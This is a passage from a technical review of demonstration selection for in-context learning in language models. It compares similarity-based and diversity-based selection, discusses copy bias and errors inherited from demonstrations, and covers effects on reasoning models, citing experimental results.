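# Relevance and Diversity Among Demonstrations in a Prompt, and Their Effect on Robustness

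## Demonstrations, similarity and prompt robustness

A large language model is a program that continues a text. One way to have it perform a task is to write a few solved examples into the prompt, the text that the model receives, and put a new question after them. Each solved example is called a demonstration (some papers say "exemplar" or "in-context example"), and the new question is called the query. The model answers using what the prompt contains, and its weights, the numbers that training produced, do not change. Researchers call this in-context learning.

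The practice became widely known through GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave it demonstrations drawn at random from each task's training data. GPT-3 could process 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, which typically left room for 10 to 100 demonstrations.

The demonstrations in a prompt are drawn from a pool of examples, which is nearly always larger than the prompt. A pool of 1,000 examples contains about 41 billion different sets of four, too many to try. *Easier to Judge than to Find* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) still describes in-context learning as highly sensitive to which demonstrations appear. Most selection methods therefore rely on a rule of thumb. Some favour examples that resemble the query, others favour examples that differ from one another, and many try to do both.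 It is a separate question whether these methods make a prompt more dependable or only raise its average score.

### A short arithmetic prompt

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares two versions of a prompt with a single demonstration. In the first, the demonstration says that Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each, and gives only the answer, 11. The query asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it had 23, used 20 for lunch and bought 6. The model wrongly answered 27. The second version changes only the demonstration, which now works out that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11 before giving the answer. With this prompt, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

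Written intermediate steps of this kind are called a chain of thought. The two problems need different methods, since Roger's takes a multiplication and the cafeteria's a subtraction, but the practice of writing the steps down carried over. Wei and colleagues also tried replacing the steps with a row of dots, and putting the steps after the answer. Neither variant did much better than no steps at all, so the benefit seems to have come from the reasoning that the model wrote out before answering. In those experiments, only models with roughly 100 billion weights or more benefited from a chain of thought.

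That was in 2022, and many later models write out their steps without an example. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested the Qwen2.5 models on school and competition mathematics and found that adding worked demonstrations to a plain instruction to reason step by step did not improve performance. The demonstrations mainly affected the format of the answer. Some of the benefit in earlier comparisons came from the scoring software, which took the last number in the output as the answer and so marked correct solutions in other formats as wrong. Older models such as LLaMA2-7B still reasoned better with demonstrations.

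Current models can still benefit from demonstrations. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports a test in which models had to track positions in a graph whose nodes were named after fruit. The prompt gave little instruction beyond completing the pattern, so the models had to infer the rule from the demonstrations. With reasoning turned off, GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy once it had 32 demonstrations. Demonstrations therefore seem to matter most when the model lacks something the prompt can supply.

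### How text becomes a vector

To choose demonstrations that resemble a query, a program must score each demonstration's similarity to the query. Usually, a separate and much smaller model, called the encoder, turns each text into an embedding. An embedding is a list of several hundred numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions.

*Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) introduced a widely used encoder. It starts from BERT, an earlier language model that produces one vector for every token, and averages those vectors so that a sentence of any length yields a single vector of fixed size. Without further training, these averages captured meaning poorly, worse than averages of older word vectors. Reimers and Gurevych therefore trained the network further on pairs of sentences that people had labelled as agreeing, contradicting or neither, until sentences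 with similar meanings had similar vectors. Finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences took BERT about 65 hours, because it had to process the two sentences of every possible pair together. With Sentence-BERT's vectors, the same search took about 5 seconds.

The standard measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

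The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the numerator is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling every entry of a doesn't change the similarity, because it depends only on the vectors' directions. The similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

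### Random and nearest-neighbour selection

The simplest way to fill a prompt is to draw demonstrations from the pool at random. Nearest-neighbour selection, which many papers call TopK, instead takes the k examples most similar to the query. It became the standard after Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) showed in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* how much GPT-3's results depended on which demonstrations it was given. They tried five random sets for judging whether film reviews were positive. Four sets gave accuracies between 93.9% and 95.8%, and the fifth gave 86.9%.

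Liu and colleagues then compared extremes. For each of 100 factual questions they put either the 10 closest or the 10 farthest pool examples into the prompt. GPT-3 answered 46% correctly with the closest and 31% with the farthest. From this they built a procedure that needs no training of the language model:

1. Encode every question in the pool.
2. Encode the query and compute its similarity to each of them.
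3. Keep the k most similar, together with their answers.
4. Place these in the prompt, closest first, and put the query at the end.

On the full Natural Questions set of factual questions, random selection of demonstrations scored 28.6%, and nearest-neighbour selection scored between 40.0% and 41.6%, depending on the encoder. Copying the answer of the nearest example scored only 24.0%, so GPT-3 was doing more than repeating answers found in the neighbours. In one case, the neighbours seem to have shown it what kind of answer was wanted. When asked where the Dewey decimal system came from, GPT-3 with random demonstrations treated the question as one about a place and named the Library of Congress. The nearest neighbours were questions about where the formula for a circle's area or the name of a dog breed came from, and some of their answers were people. With these demonstrations, GPT-3 named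 Melvil Dewey.

The method did not always beat random selection. On TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, it scored 57.5% with an ordinary encoder, against 59.2% for random selection. It did better than random selection only with encoders further trained to compare sentences, and that training made results slightly worse on film reviews. How relevant a demonstration is therefore depends on who or what measures it, and two texts that are close together under one encoder may be far apart under another.

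Nearest-neighbour selection spread because it takes little compute, gives the same result on every run and works with models whose internals users cannot access. *In-Context Learning with Iterative Demonstration Selection* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) named it and random selection as the two common practices for such models. *The Role of Diversity in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models* (Xiao, Zhao and Huang, 2025) reported that nearest-neighbour selection was still the baseline new methods had to beat, and attributed this to its simplicity and consistent results.

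### Relevance and diversity

Relevance is how similar a demonstration is to the query, usually measured by cosine similarity. Diversity is how much the chosen demonstrations differ from one another, and for a given set it does not depend on the query. It can be measured simply as 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs in the set. Xiao and colleagues use a similar measure, scoring each candidate by 1 minus its average similarity to the examples already in the set.

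Suppose the query is "A baker makes 48 rolls, sells a quarter of them and packs the rest in bags of 6. How many bags does she fill?" The answer is 6, because she sells 12 rolls and has 36 left. A set of three demonstrations for this query can be high or low in relevance, and high or low in diversity.

| Relevance | Diversity | The three demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Three more bakers who sell a quarter of their rolls and bag the rest, with different numbers |
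| High | High | A baker who sells a quarter of a batch; a grocer who packs oranges in bags of 6; a cook who uses some eggs and counts those left |
| Low | Low | Three questions about the missing angle of a triangle, with different numbers |
| Low | High | The missing angle of a triangle; the date ten days before a given day; the chance of rolling two sixes |

Random selection from a broad pool tends to produce a set that belongs in the bottom row. Qin and colleagues therefore use it to represent diversity in their comparisons, but the variety arises only by chance, and random selection from a narrow pool will return three triangles.

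When a prompt has room for only k demonstrations, the k nearest neighbours have the highest total relevance by construction. Replacing one of them with a more different example therefore lowers total relevance, or leaves it unchanged if there is a tie. But any near-copies among the neighbours take up places that more varied examples could fill. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) tested the extreme case, exact copies. Repeating the same five short examples, which doubled the prompt's length, did not improve GPT-3's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage, whereas ten separate examples did better than five.

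Demonstrations that are all very similar to the query must also resemble one another, so high relevance limits diversity. Suppose three demonstrations each have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the query, and diversity is 1 minus their average pairwise cosine similarity. If they are identical, their diversity is 0. They are most diverse when they are spread evenly around the query, like the legs of a tripod around its centre line. If each vector has length 1, the components along the query contribute 0.9² = 0.81 to the similarity of any two demonstrations. The component perpendicular to the query has squared length 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. Three perpendicular components can all be at most 120° apart, which reduces the average similarity by half of 0.19, or 0.095. The average similarity is therefore at least 0.81 − 0.095 = 0.715, and diversity is at most 0.285. If relevance is only 0.5, the maximum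 diversity rises to 1.125.

Current models can read far more than 2,048 tokens, but Xiao and colleagues give three reasons for keeping the set of demonstrations small: limits on context, the cost of processing long prompts, and the observation that too many demonstrations can lower performance. The evidence on the third point is mixed. In *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026), one example per reading level improved the models' ranking of documents by difficulty. Further examples did not improve the ranking, but they continued to make the exact levels the models assigned more accurate. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), a benchmark of questions about dates and clock times, reports that GPT-5-nano's accuracy fell from 76.6% with two demonstrations to 67.8% with eight. But the researchers counted missing answers as wrong, and the model returned only 412 of 500 answers with eight demonstrations, against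 478 with two. Among the answers returned, accuracy would be about 82% with eight demonstrations and 80% with two.

The choice between relevance and diversity seems to matter less when a prompt has more demonstrations. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), which used a Mistral model to detect illicit advertising, compared random selection with selection by shared words and by embeddings. Random selection did worse, but the gap narrowed from about 32 demonstrations onward.

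### Four kinds of robustness

Prompt robustness is how little a model's answers change, or worsen, when the demonstrations, their order or the kind of query changes. It differs from accuracy because a selection method may produce more right answers on average and still fail badly with some sets of demonstrations. Researchers use "robustness" for several different properties, and a method that improves one may not improve the others.

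Liu and colleagues used their five random draws to examine stability across demonstration sets. The pool, the queries and the number of demonstrations stay fixed while the selection varies, and a robust prompt scores about the same each time. Nearest-neighbour selection makes this hard to judge because it returns the same set for a given query on every run. The score may still depend on particular examples, but this won't show until somebody changes the pool or the encoder.

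Stability across orders concerns a fixed set of demonstrations. Shuffling them may change a sensitive model's answer because a different example is now next to the query. Relevance and diversity, as defined above, do not depend on order, so shuffling leaves both scores unchanged. If shuffling changes a model's answers less when the set is diverse, the explanation must lie in how the model uses the examples.

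Distribution shift means that the queries differ in kind from the demonstrations in the pool. Xiao and colleagues give the example of someone who has many elementary-school problems and wants to solve one from middle school. Even the nearest neighbour may then be very different from the query, and similar wording is a weaker sign that the same method applies. Robustness here means losing little accuracy compared with using a pool that matches the queries.

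Demonstration pools also contain mistakes. An example may have the wrong answer, or reach the right answer through a chain of thought with a false step. A prompt is robust to such errors if the model still answers correctly when some of its demonstrations are wrong. The selection rule largely determines which queries are affected. Under random selection, a faulty example has a small chance of appearing in the prompt for any query, while nearest-neighbour selection includes it for every query that closely resembles it.

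## How demonstrations too similar to the query can mislead

Nearest-neighbour selection may give a faulty demonstration to the queries on which the model is most likely to make the same mistake. In *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) observed GPT-3 repeating errors from demonstrations that closely resembled the query, and called this effect "misleading by similarity".

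They wanted to avoid writing chains of thought by hand. They assumed they had only a list of test questions, with no solved examples, so the model had to solve the demonstrations itself. Their model was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3. Given a question and the words "Let's think step by step", it wrote a chain of thought and an answer. The question, chain and answer then served as a demonstration, whether or not the answer was right.

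The main test used MultiArith, a set of 600 arithmetic word problems. For each query, one method chose the eight other questions most similar to it, as measured by Sentence-BERT, and another chose eight at random.

| Prompt | Accuracy on MultiArith |
|---|---|
| No demonstrations, only "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% |
| Eight similar questions, chains by GPT-3 | 82.8% |
| Eight random questions, chains by GPT-3 | 86.2% |
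| Eight demonstrations written by people | 91.7% |

Similar demonstrations were better than none but worse than random ones. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues looked at the 128 questions that GPT-3 had got wrong without demonstrations. GPT-3 still got 60 of them (46.9%) wrong with similar demonstrations, compared with 33 (25.8%) with random ones.

The overall accuracies imply about 103 errors with similar demonstrations and 83 with random ones. Subtracting the questions that stayed wrong shows how many of the 472 questions GPT-3 had solved unaided it now got wrong, which is about 43 with similar demonstrations and 50 with random ones. The entire advantage of random selection came from questions the model had got wrong unaided. Similar demonstrations seem to have kept GPT-3 close to its unaided answers, including the wrong ones.

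### The potato questions

In one query, a chef has to cook 15 potatoes, has already cooked 8, and needs 9 minutes for each. The query asks, "how long will it take him to cook the rest?" Seven potatoes remain, so the answer is 63 minutes. Zhang and colleagues print two of the demonstrations that nearest-neighbour selection chose for this query, and both ask the same question with different numbers.

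| | Potatoes | Already cooked | Minutes each | Correct answer | GPT-3's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | 9 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 21 |
| Second demonstration | 13 | 5 | 6 | 48 | 78 |
| Query | 15 | 8 | 9 | 63 | 135 |

The first chain calculates the time for the 7 potatoes that the chef has already cooked, 7 × 3 minutes, and adds 3 minutes for each of the 2 that remain. This sum is the time for all 9 potatoes, but the correct answer is the time for only the remaining 2, which is 2 × 3 minutes. The chain also gets the sum wrong, giving 21 instead of 27.

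The second chain calculates that the chef has spent 30 minutes so far and that the 8 remaining potatoes will take 48 minutes, which is the correct answer. It then adds the 30 minutes and ends with 78.

With these demonstrations in the prompt, GPT-3 began its answer to the query in the same way. It counted 9 minutes for each of the 8 potatoes already cooked and each of the other 7, for a total of 8 × 9 + 7 × 9 = 135. GPT-3 repeated the misreading of "the rest" as "all", but this time it added correctly.

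With random demonstrations, the model subtracted 8 from 15, multiplied by 9 and answered 63. The two random demonstrations in the paper are no more accurate than the potato ones. In one, adults pay $5 at a restaurant and children eat free, but the chain adds the number of children to the bill. The other divides 35 pictures among 5 albums and gets 15 for each album instead of 7, an answer the paper marks as correct. But neither error concerns the meaning of "the rest", and the question about albums uses the same phrase, with a chain that subtracts correctly.

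### The same methods with correct chains

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on two other datasets, GSM8K (school word problems) and AQuA (multiple-choice algebra), using the human-written step-by-step solutions that come with the training questions.

| Prompt | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations, only "Let's think step by step" | 40.7% | 33.5% |
| Fixed demonstrations written by people | 46.9% | 35.8% |
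| Random training questions, human chains | 47.6% | 36.2% |
| Similar training questions, human chains | 48.0% | 39.7% |

Similar demonstrations did best here, so similarity alone cannot explain the failure on MultiArith. The more likely cause is similarity combined with errors in the demonstrations. When GPT-3 gets a question wrong, it tends to get similar questions wrong in the same way, so nearest-neighbour selection collects several examples of the same mistake. Random selection also picks wrong reasoning chains, but their mistakes are mostly of other kinds.

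The control has two weaknesses. The lead over random selection is small, about 5 of 1,319 questions on GSM8K and 9 of 254 on AQuA. Zhang and colleagues also did not test both kinds of chain on the same dataset, so differences between the datasets may explain part of the reversal. A cleaner test would have kept the MultiArith neighbours and corrected their chains.

### Auto-CoT

Their remedy, Auto-CoT, still lets the model write the chains but spreads the demonstrations over different kinds of question:

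1. Encode every question with Sentence-BERT.
2. Divide the questions into k clusters, where k is the number of demonstrations, usually 8. The algorithm, k-means, assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the clusters settle.
3. Within each cluster, rank the questions by their distance from the centre.
4. Starting with the most central question, have the model write a chain. Keep the first example whose question has at most 60 tokens and whose chain has at most 5 steps.
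5. Put the k examples in the prompt and use the same prompt for every query.

None of this depends on relevance to the individual query. The length limits exist because wrong demonstrations often had long questions and long chains. On the arithmetic datasets other than AQuA, the answer must also appear in the chain, which guards against chains that do not lead to their stated answer. When Zhang and colleagues created such mismatches by shuffling the answers among hand-written demonstrations, accuracy on MultiArith fell from 91.7% to 17.0%.

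Auto-CoT matched or beat hand-written demonstrations on all ten datasets tested. It scored 92.0% against 91.7% on MultiArith, 47.9% against 46.9% on GSM8K, and 99.9% against 97.2% on a coin-flip task. With another OpenAI model, Codex, it scored higher on two datasets but lower on MultiArith, 93.2% against 96.8%. The comparison somewhat favours Auto-CoT because it built a new prompt for each dataset, while the same hand-written prompt was used for five of the six arithmetic datasets.

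On MultiArith, Auto-CoT also beat random selection by 5.8 points. But random selection had no length limits, so this gap combines the effects of clustering and the length limits.

### How many demonstrations were wrong

To support the clustering step, Zhang and colleagues suppose that all the wrong demonstrations come from one of eight clusters. They argue that if the prompt takes one question from each cluster, the chance that all eight demonstrations are correct is higher than 7/8, or 87.5%.

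This does not follow, because the assumption guarantees only that at least seven of the eight demonstrations are correct. The eighth depends on the question chosen from the bad cluster. In the worst MultiArith cluster, GPT-3 answered 52.3% of the questions wrongly, so if that question were picked at random, the chance that all eight demonstrations are correct would be only 47.7%.

The assumption is also doubtful. GPT-3 answered 128 of the 600 questions wrong, an error rate of 21.3%. A cluster with an error rate of 52.3% could contain all 128 errors only if it had about 245 questions. If the eight clusters were equal in size, the other seven would have an average error rate of (8 × 21.3 − 52.3) / 7, or about 17%. Picking one random question from each cluster would then give 1.7 wrong demonstrations on average, and all eight would be correct at most 13% of the time.

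The measured numbers are closer to this estimate than to the one from the 7/8 argument. Over three runs without the filters, Auto-CoT's MultiArith prompt averaged 1.3 wrong demonstrations out of 8. The filters reduced this to 0.3. They also lowered the number on eight of the other nine datasets, so they are a large part of why the prompts are mostly correct.

Clustering limits how many demonstrations can contain the error the model typically makes on questions like the query. Eight random questions from the worst cluster would include about four that the model answers incorrectly, probably with related mistakes, but Auto-CoT takes only one question from that cluster. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of wrong demonstrations and compared Auto-CoT with sampling demonstrations from the query's own cluster. Wrong demonstrations affected Auto-CoT less, and its accuracy did not fall much even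 when half of its demonstrations were wrong.

### Copied labels

Copying is easier to measure when a demonstration consists of a sentence and a one-word label. *Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022) studied GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, which have 6 and 20 billion weights and had not been fine-tuned for in-context learning. The models classified customer reviews as positive or negative, with one demonstration identical to the query.

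| Label on the identical demonstration | GPT-J repeated it | GPT-NeoX repeated it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Incorrect | 73.9% | 81.7% |

With ordinary random demonstrations, GPT-J classified 84.4% of these reviews correctly. If the identical demonstration had had no effect, the model's predictions would have matched an incorrect label only about 16% of the time.

A demonstration that closely resembles the query can also lead the model to repeat that demonstration's label. In one example, the query calls a music player cool but "not worth the price", and one demonstration calls a player "not worth any price". The model answered "great" when that demonstration was labeled "great", and "terrible" when it was labeled "terrible".

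These results qualified an influential finding from earlier that year. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) had reported that demonstrations help mainly by showing what the inputs and the possible labels look like, and that it matters little whether each input has the right label. Lyu and colleagues also found that correct labels mattered little when the demonstrations were chosen at random. Replacing the labels with random ones lowered GPT-J's accuracy on the reviews only from 84.4% to 82.3%. With nearest neighbours, random labels gave significantly lower accuracy than correct ones. The closer a demonstration is to the query, the more its correctness matters, which agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found for chains of thought.

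Lyu and colleagues also looked for ways to reduce copying when no labelled examples exist. They took sentences from a large collection of text and gave them random labels. Across six datasets, GPT-J averaged 60.7% with randomly chosen sentences and 58.5% with the query's nearest neighbours. They then replaced each neighbour with the sentence next to it in the source, which was usually on a similar subject but less close to the query. They also changed the labels to synonyms, such as "good" for "great", so that the model could not just copy them. The two changes together raised the average to 65.8%.

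*Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning* (2024) describes a vowel-counting task in which a model may answer 1 or 2 for "Florida", copying a demonstration's answer, when the correct number is 3. The paper traces such errors to particular neurons, small units of the network. *Contrast Matters* (2026) found that fine-tuning can also encourage copying when the training prompts contain only similar examples.

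Some models don't copy the closest demonstration. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a test in which copying and following the prompt's rules give different answers. A prompt might define the ending "-or" for big, "-il" for small, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It shows made-up words for "small one", "small many" and "big one", then asks for "big many". Following the rules gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the endings of the "big one" example gives "wug-or-um".

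Yang and colleagues compared the probabilities that 17 models gave to two answers, one copied from the closest example and one that followed the rules. Six models gave at least 70% of the combined probability to the copied answer, eight gave it at most 30%, and three fell in between. Size did not explain the difference, since Pythia-12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B followed the rules. Removing the closest example made the copied answer less likely, but removing unrelated lines had little effect.

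### Agents that reuse their own work

An agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as running code. Many agents store their finished tasks and retrieve the ones most similar to a new task as demonstrations. The model then learns from its own unchecked answers, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested three agents that ran on GPT-4o-mini. The more closely a stored task resembled the current one, the more closely the new output resembled the stored output. One agent answered questions about hospital records and started with 100 stored examples. It scored 16.9% with a fixed memory, 13.0% when it saved all its work, and 38.9% when it saved only work that matched the known correct answer. Few real users have such an answer key, but the agent still scored 31.4% when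 a language model judged what to save. A driving agent scored lower with a language model as judge (37.0%) than with a fixed memory (40.5%).

Deleting a bad record may not solve the problem, because the error can influence new work that is then saved to memory too (*More Memory, Worse Agents*, 2026). A record that was correct when the agent saved it can also mislead later. In *Experience Rot* (2026), six models completed only 3% to 10% of certain tasks without earlier experience. Valid experience made the tasks possible, but the models lost much of that gain when the experience was out of date.

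### Correct demonstrations and reasoning models

Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Wang, Liang and colleagues reported in *From Harm to Help* (September 2025) that even high-quality demonstrations made these models perform worse.

The researchers tested three Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, and two models with 7 and 32 billion parameters trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. The queries came from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. For each query, the researchers retrieved the most similar problems from a collection of 114,000 and put them in the prompt with full solutions by DeepSeek-R1.

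Adding demonstrations lowered accuracy for every model on both benchmarks. On AIME, accuracy fell by about 6 to 16 percentage points with one demonstration and by up to 35 with three. On GPQA, it fell by 1 to 5 points with one demonstration and by 4 to 8 with three. Without demonstrations, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 42.0% of the AIME problems and 51.3% of the GPQA questions.

Wang and colleagues give two explanations, each based on individual cases. The first is that the model treats a similar problem as identical and copies its steps. In their main example, both problems use the digits 1 to 8. The demonstration arranges the digits into two four-digit numbers that are as close together as possible, and splits them into two groups that each sum to around 18. The query is about divisibility by 22. The model carried over the split and concluded that the digits in odd positions must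 add up to 18, as must those in even positions.

Wang and colleagues treat this conclusion as a mistake, but it is true if the number uses each digit once. The digits add up to 36, and divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to differ by a multiple of 11. The difference must also be even, because the total is even, so it is 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would need sums of 29 and 7, but four different digits add up to at least 10, so both sums are 18. The example is therefore weaker evidence of harm than it first appears, although the model may have copied the step without justifying it and did ignore the other requirement, that the last digit be even.

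The second explanation is that models fail to transfer a useful method. One demonstration handles a rule about neighbours by listing every adjacent pair. The query has 16 chairs in a row and forbids choosing a chair if both of its neighbours are also chosen. The same approach would list the chairs and rule out every run of three, but the model ruled out every adjacent pair, a much stricter condition. In a physics example, the demonstration calculates a particle's lifetime at rest, adjusts it for the particle's speed and finds the distance travelled, but the model left out the adjustment.

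### The proposed fix

Wang and colleagues first had the model write its chain of thought with the demonstration in view, then answer from only the question and that chain. This did better than an ordinary prompt with one demonstration but worse than a prompt with none, presumably because the copying had already affected the chain.

Their full method, Insight-to-Solve (I2S), removes the demonstration earlier:

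1. The model compares the two questions and lists their similarities and differences.
2. It reads the demonstration's solution and notes which techniques could carry over.
3. It solves the query using these notes, without seeing the demonstration's solution.

A longer version, I2S+, adds up to three rounds in which the model suggests, reviews and makes corrections.

| Model | Benchmark | No demonstration | I2S | I2S+ |
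|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2025 | 42.0% | 48.0% | 51.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | AIME 2025 | 50.0% | 54.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2025 | 36.0% | 41.3% | 42.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GPQA | 51.3% | 53.3% | 55.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | GPQA | 59.5% | 59.6% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPQA | 39.0% | 40.3% | 42.4% |

GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, rose from 34% to 48% on AIME with I2S.

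It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the demonstrations, because I2S also uses more computation. On AIME, the 14-billion-weight model scored 54.0% with I2S, but 56.7% when it criticised and revised its own answers without any demonstrations. Taking the most common of 32 independent answers gave all three models slightly higher AIME scores than I2S+. The I2S+ scores are also somewhat inflated, because each is the best result from the three rounds of correction.

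### Whether correct demonstrations mislead

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a demonstration can do harm even if it contains no errors. They do not show that similarity is responsible, because the experiment had no random or dissimilar demonstrations for comparison. Length is another possible cause. The DeepSeek-R1 solutions used for AIME averaged about 6,100 tokens, so three would take up more than 18,000 tokens in a context of at most 32,000, leaving much less room for the model's own reasoning.

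Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, built one set of demonstrations for each query from the most similar questions in the pool and another from the least similar. They also tried a set chosen without regard to similarity. The chains of thought came from the datasets themselves. Averaged over five models, including Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, the most similar sets did worse than the others on geometry, number theory and questions about detective stories. But on a task of sorting bank customers' requests into 77 types, the most similar set did better than the least similar one.

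Their explanation is that similar wording is a poor guide to whether two problems need the same method. In one geometry query, a right-angled triangle has sides of 60 and 80, and a line from the right angle meets the longest side at 90°. The solution uses areas or similar triangles. The retrieved demonstration also has right-angled triangles and an unknown length, but its triangles all have angles of 30°, 60° and 90°. It correctly finds the unknown by halving one length twice, but that method doesn't help with the query.

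Unlike Wang and colleagues, Chung and colleagues found that adding demonstrations can help. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on geometry rose from 66.2% with 16 demonstrations to 73.1% with 128. The two results may be compatible, since Wang and colleagues compared prompts containing up to three very long solutions with prompts containing none, while Chung and colleagues compared larger sets of demonstrations. Even so, the results rule out any general claim that demonstrations harm reasoning models.

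Demonstrations with wrong answers do not always do harm. Llama 3.1 8B scored 35.6% on geometry when its prompt contained 16 of its own reasoning chains with wrong answers, and 23.6% when it contained the datasets' correct chains. Chung and colleagues think a model can follow its own style of reasoning more easily. They had not chosen these demonstrations for similarity to the query, so the mistakes in them were less likely to match those the model was likely to make on the query.

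When a demonstration is almost identical to the query, it is harder for a model to detect that the demonstrated method no longer applies. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) made small edits to 279 competition problems so that the original solutions no longer worked. One original asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten are sitting together, which is 1/12. The edited version asks for the probability that the second person chosen is sitting next to both of the others, which is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes answered 1/12 to the edited version even without a demonstration. Huang and colleagues found that adding the original problem and its correct solution to the prompt could make such errors worse. Nearest-neighbour selection would usually choose the original problem as a demonstration, because an embedding search nearly always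 ranked it first.

When the demonstrated method also works for the query, close demonstrations can be extremely effective. *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026) reports tests of GPT-5.2 in five subject areas. On economics problems, the model scored 88.3% without demonstrations, 77.5% with ten fully worked examples of related tasks that needed different formulas, and 99.7% with ten worked examples of the same task. With same-task examples, accuracy was at least 98.6% in all five areas.

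## How demonstrations unlike the query lose their value

A demonstration that differs from the query may show no step that the query needs, take up space that a better example could fill, or lead the model to treat the query as the wrong kind of problem. Suppose a baker makes 48 rolls, sells a quarter and packs the rest in bags of 6, and the query asks how many bags there are. A question about a triangle's missing angle shows no usable step. A fourth question about packing fruit repeats a step already in the prompt and takes the place of one about subtracting a quarter. Several questions that ask only how many rolls are left might lead the model to answer 36 and never count the bags.

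Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, define a quantity that separates these cases. The utility of demonstration i in a set D is

utility(i) = R(D without i) − R(D)

R is the risk, the model's expected error rate on a given kind of query. If the model gets 20% of queries wrong without the demonstration and 15% wrong with it, the utility is 5 percentage points. A demonstration with no usable step has near-zero utility. One that wastes space may have positive utility, but less than its best replacement would. A misleading one has negative utility, even if its own answer is correct, because the formula depends only on the model's error rate on the queries.

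### Missing steps and wasted space

*BDH-CQ* (2026) reports a clear case of a missing step, though in a specialised recurrent model rather than a standard language model. On an ordering task of length 8, the model solved none of 24 queries when every demonstration was shorter than the query. It solved 12 of the same 24 when one demonstration of length 8 was added.

An earlier experiment shows how poorly chosen demonstrations hurt performance when their number is fixed. In *How Do In-Context Examples Affect Compositional Generalization?*, An, Lin and colleagues (2023) had six OpenAI models of that time translate sentences into logical formulas. For example, "The goose rolled a baby in a room" becomes ROLL(GOOSE, IN(BABY, ROOM)). The query might be "Jackson in a room observed a baby", where "in a room" describes the subject instead of the object. Each prompt had ten demonstrations, which together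 contained practically every word of the query but never the exact combination under test. One version of the prompt covered only the query's words, and the other also favoured sentences with a grammatical structure similar to the query's.

| Model | Words covered | Words covered, similar structure |
|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 60.9% | 75.6% |
| text-davinci-002 | 48.6% | 66.3% |
| davinci | 26.7% | 44.0% |

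The gap ranged from 14.6 to 22.3 points across all six models. The examples in the weaker prompts were correct and had the right words, but they took up space that structurally closer examples could have filled.

An and colleagues also tested diversity and complexity. To make a set diverse, they gave a candidate no credit for structures already in a chosen example. To vary complexity, they favoured sentences with either shallow grammatical trees (simple examples) or deep ones (complex examples). Diverse sets and simple examples both helped when the query moved a phrase to a new role, where simple examples scored about 10 points higher than complex ones. Neither made much difference when the query had up to 12 nested or chained clauses, because the pool had no example with more than two to select. The sentences were synthetic and each condition was run once, so the smaller differences are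 less certain than the gaps in the table.

### Demonstrations as evidence about the task

Demonstrations also indicate which task the model should perform. If a prompt shows that 2 and 2 give 4, the rule could be addition or multiplication. A second example in which 3 and 5 give 15 rules out addition. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, analyse this process with Bayes' rule. Leaving aside the instruction and the query, the weight on a possible task t after N demonstrations is

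P(t | demonstrations) ∝ P(t) × p(x₁, y₁ | t) × … × p(x_N, y_N | t)

Here P(t) is the weight on task t before any demonstrations, and each other factor is the probability of one question and answer if t is the task. When the demonstrations come from the intended task, the weight on every other task shrinks exponentially as N grows. The task that is hardest to tell apart from the intended one sets the rate. But if the demonstrations come from a related task that the query does not belong to, the same multiplication puts more and more weight on that wrong task.

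Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*. In their prompts, an asterisk before two words means to replace each word with its opposite, and a hash sign after them means to swap their order. With both symbols, "Rich Humble" becomes "Proud Poor". The prompt contained examples of each operation alone and usually a few that combined them, and the query always needed both.

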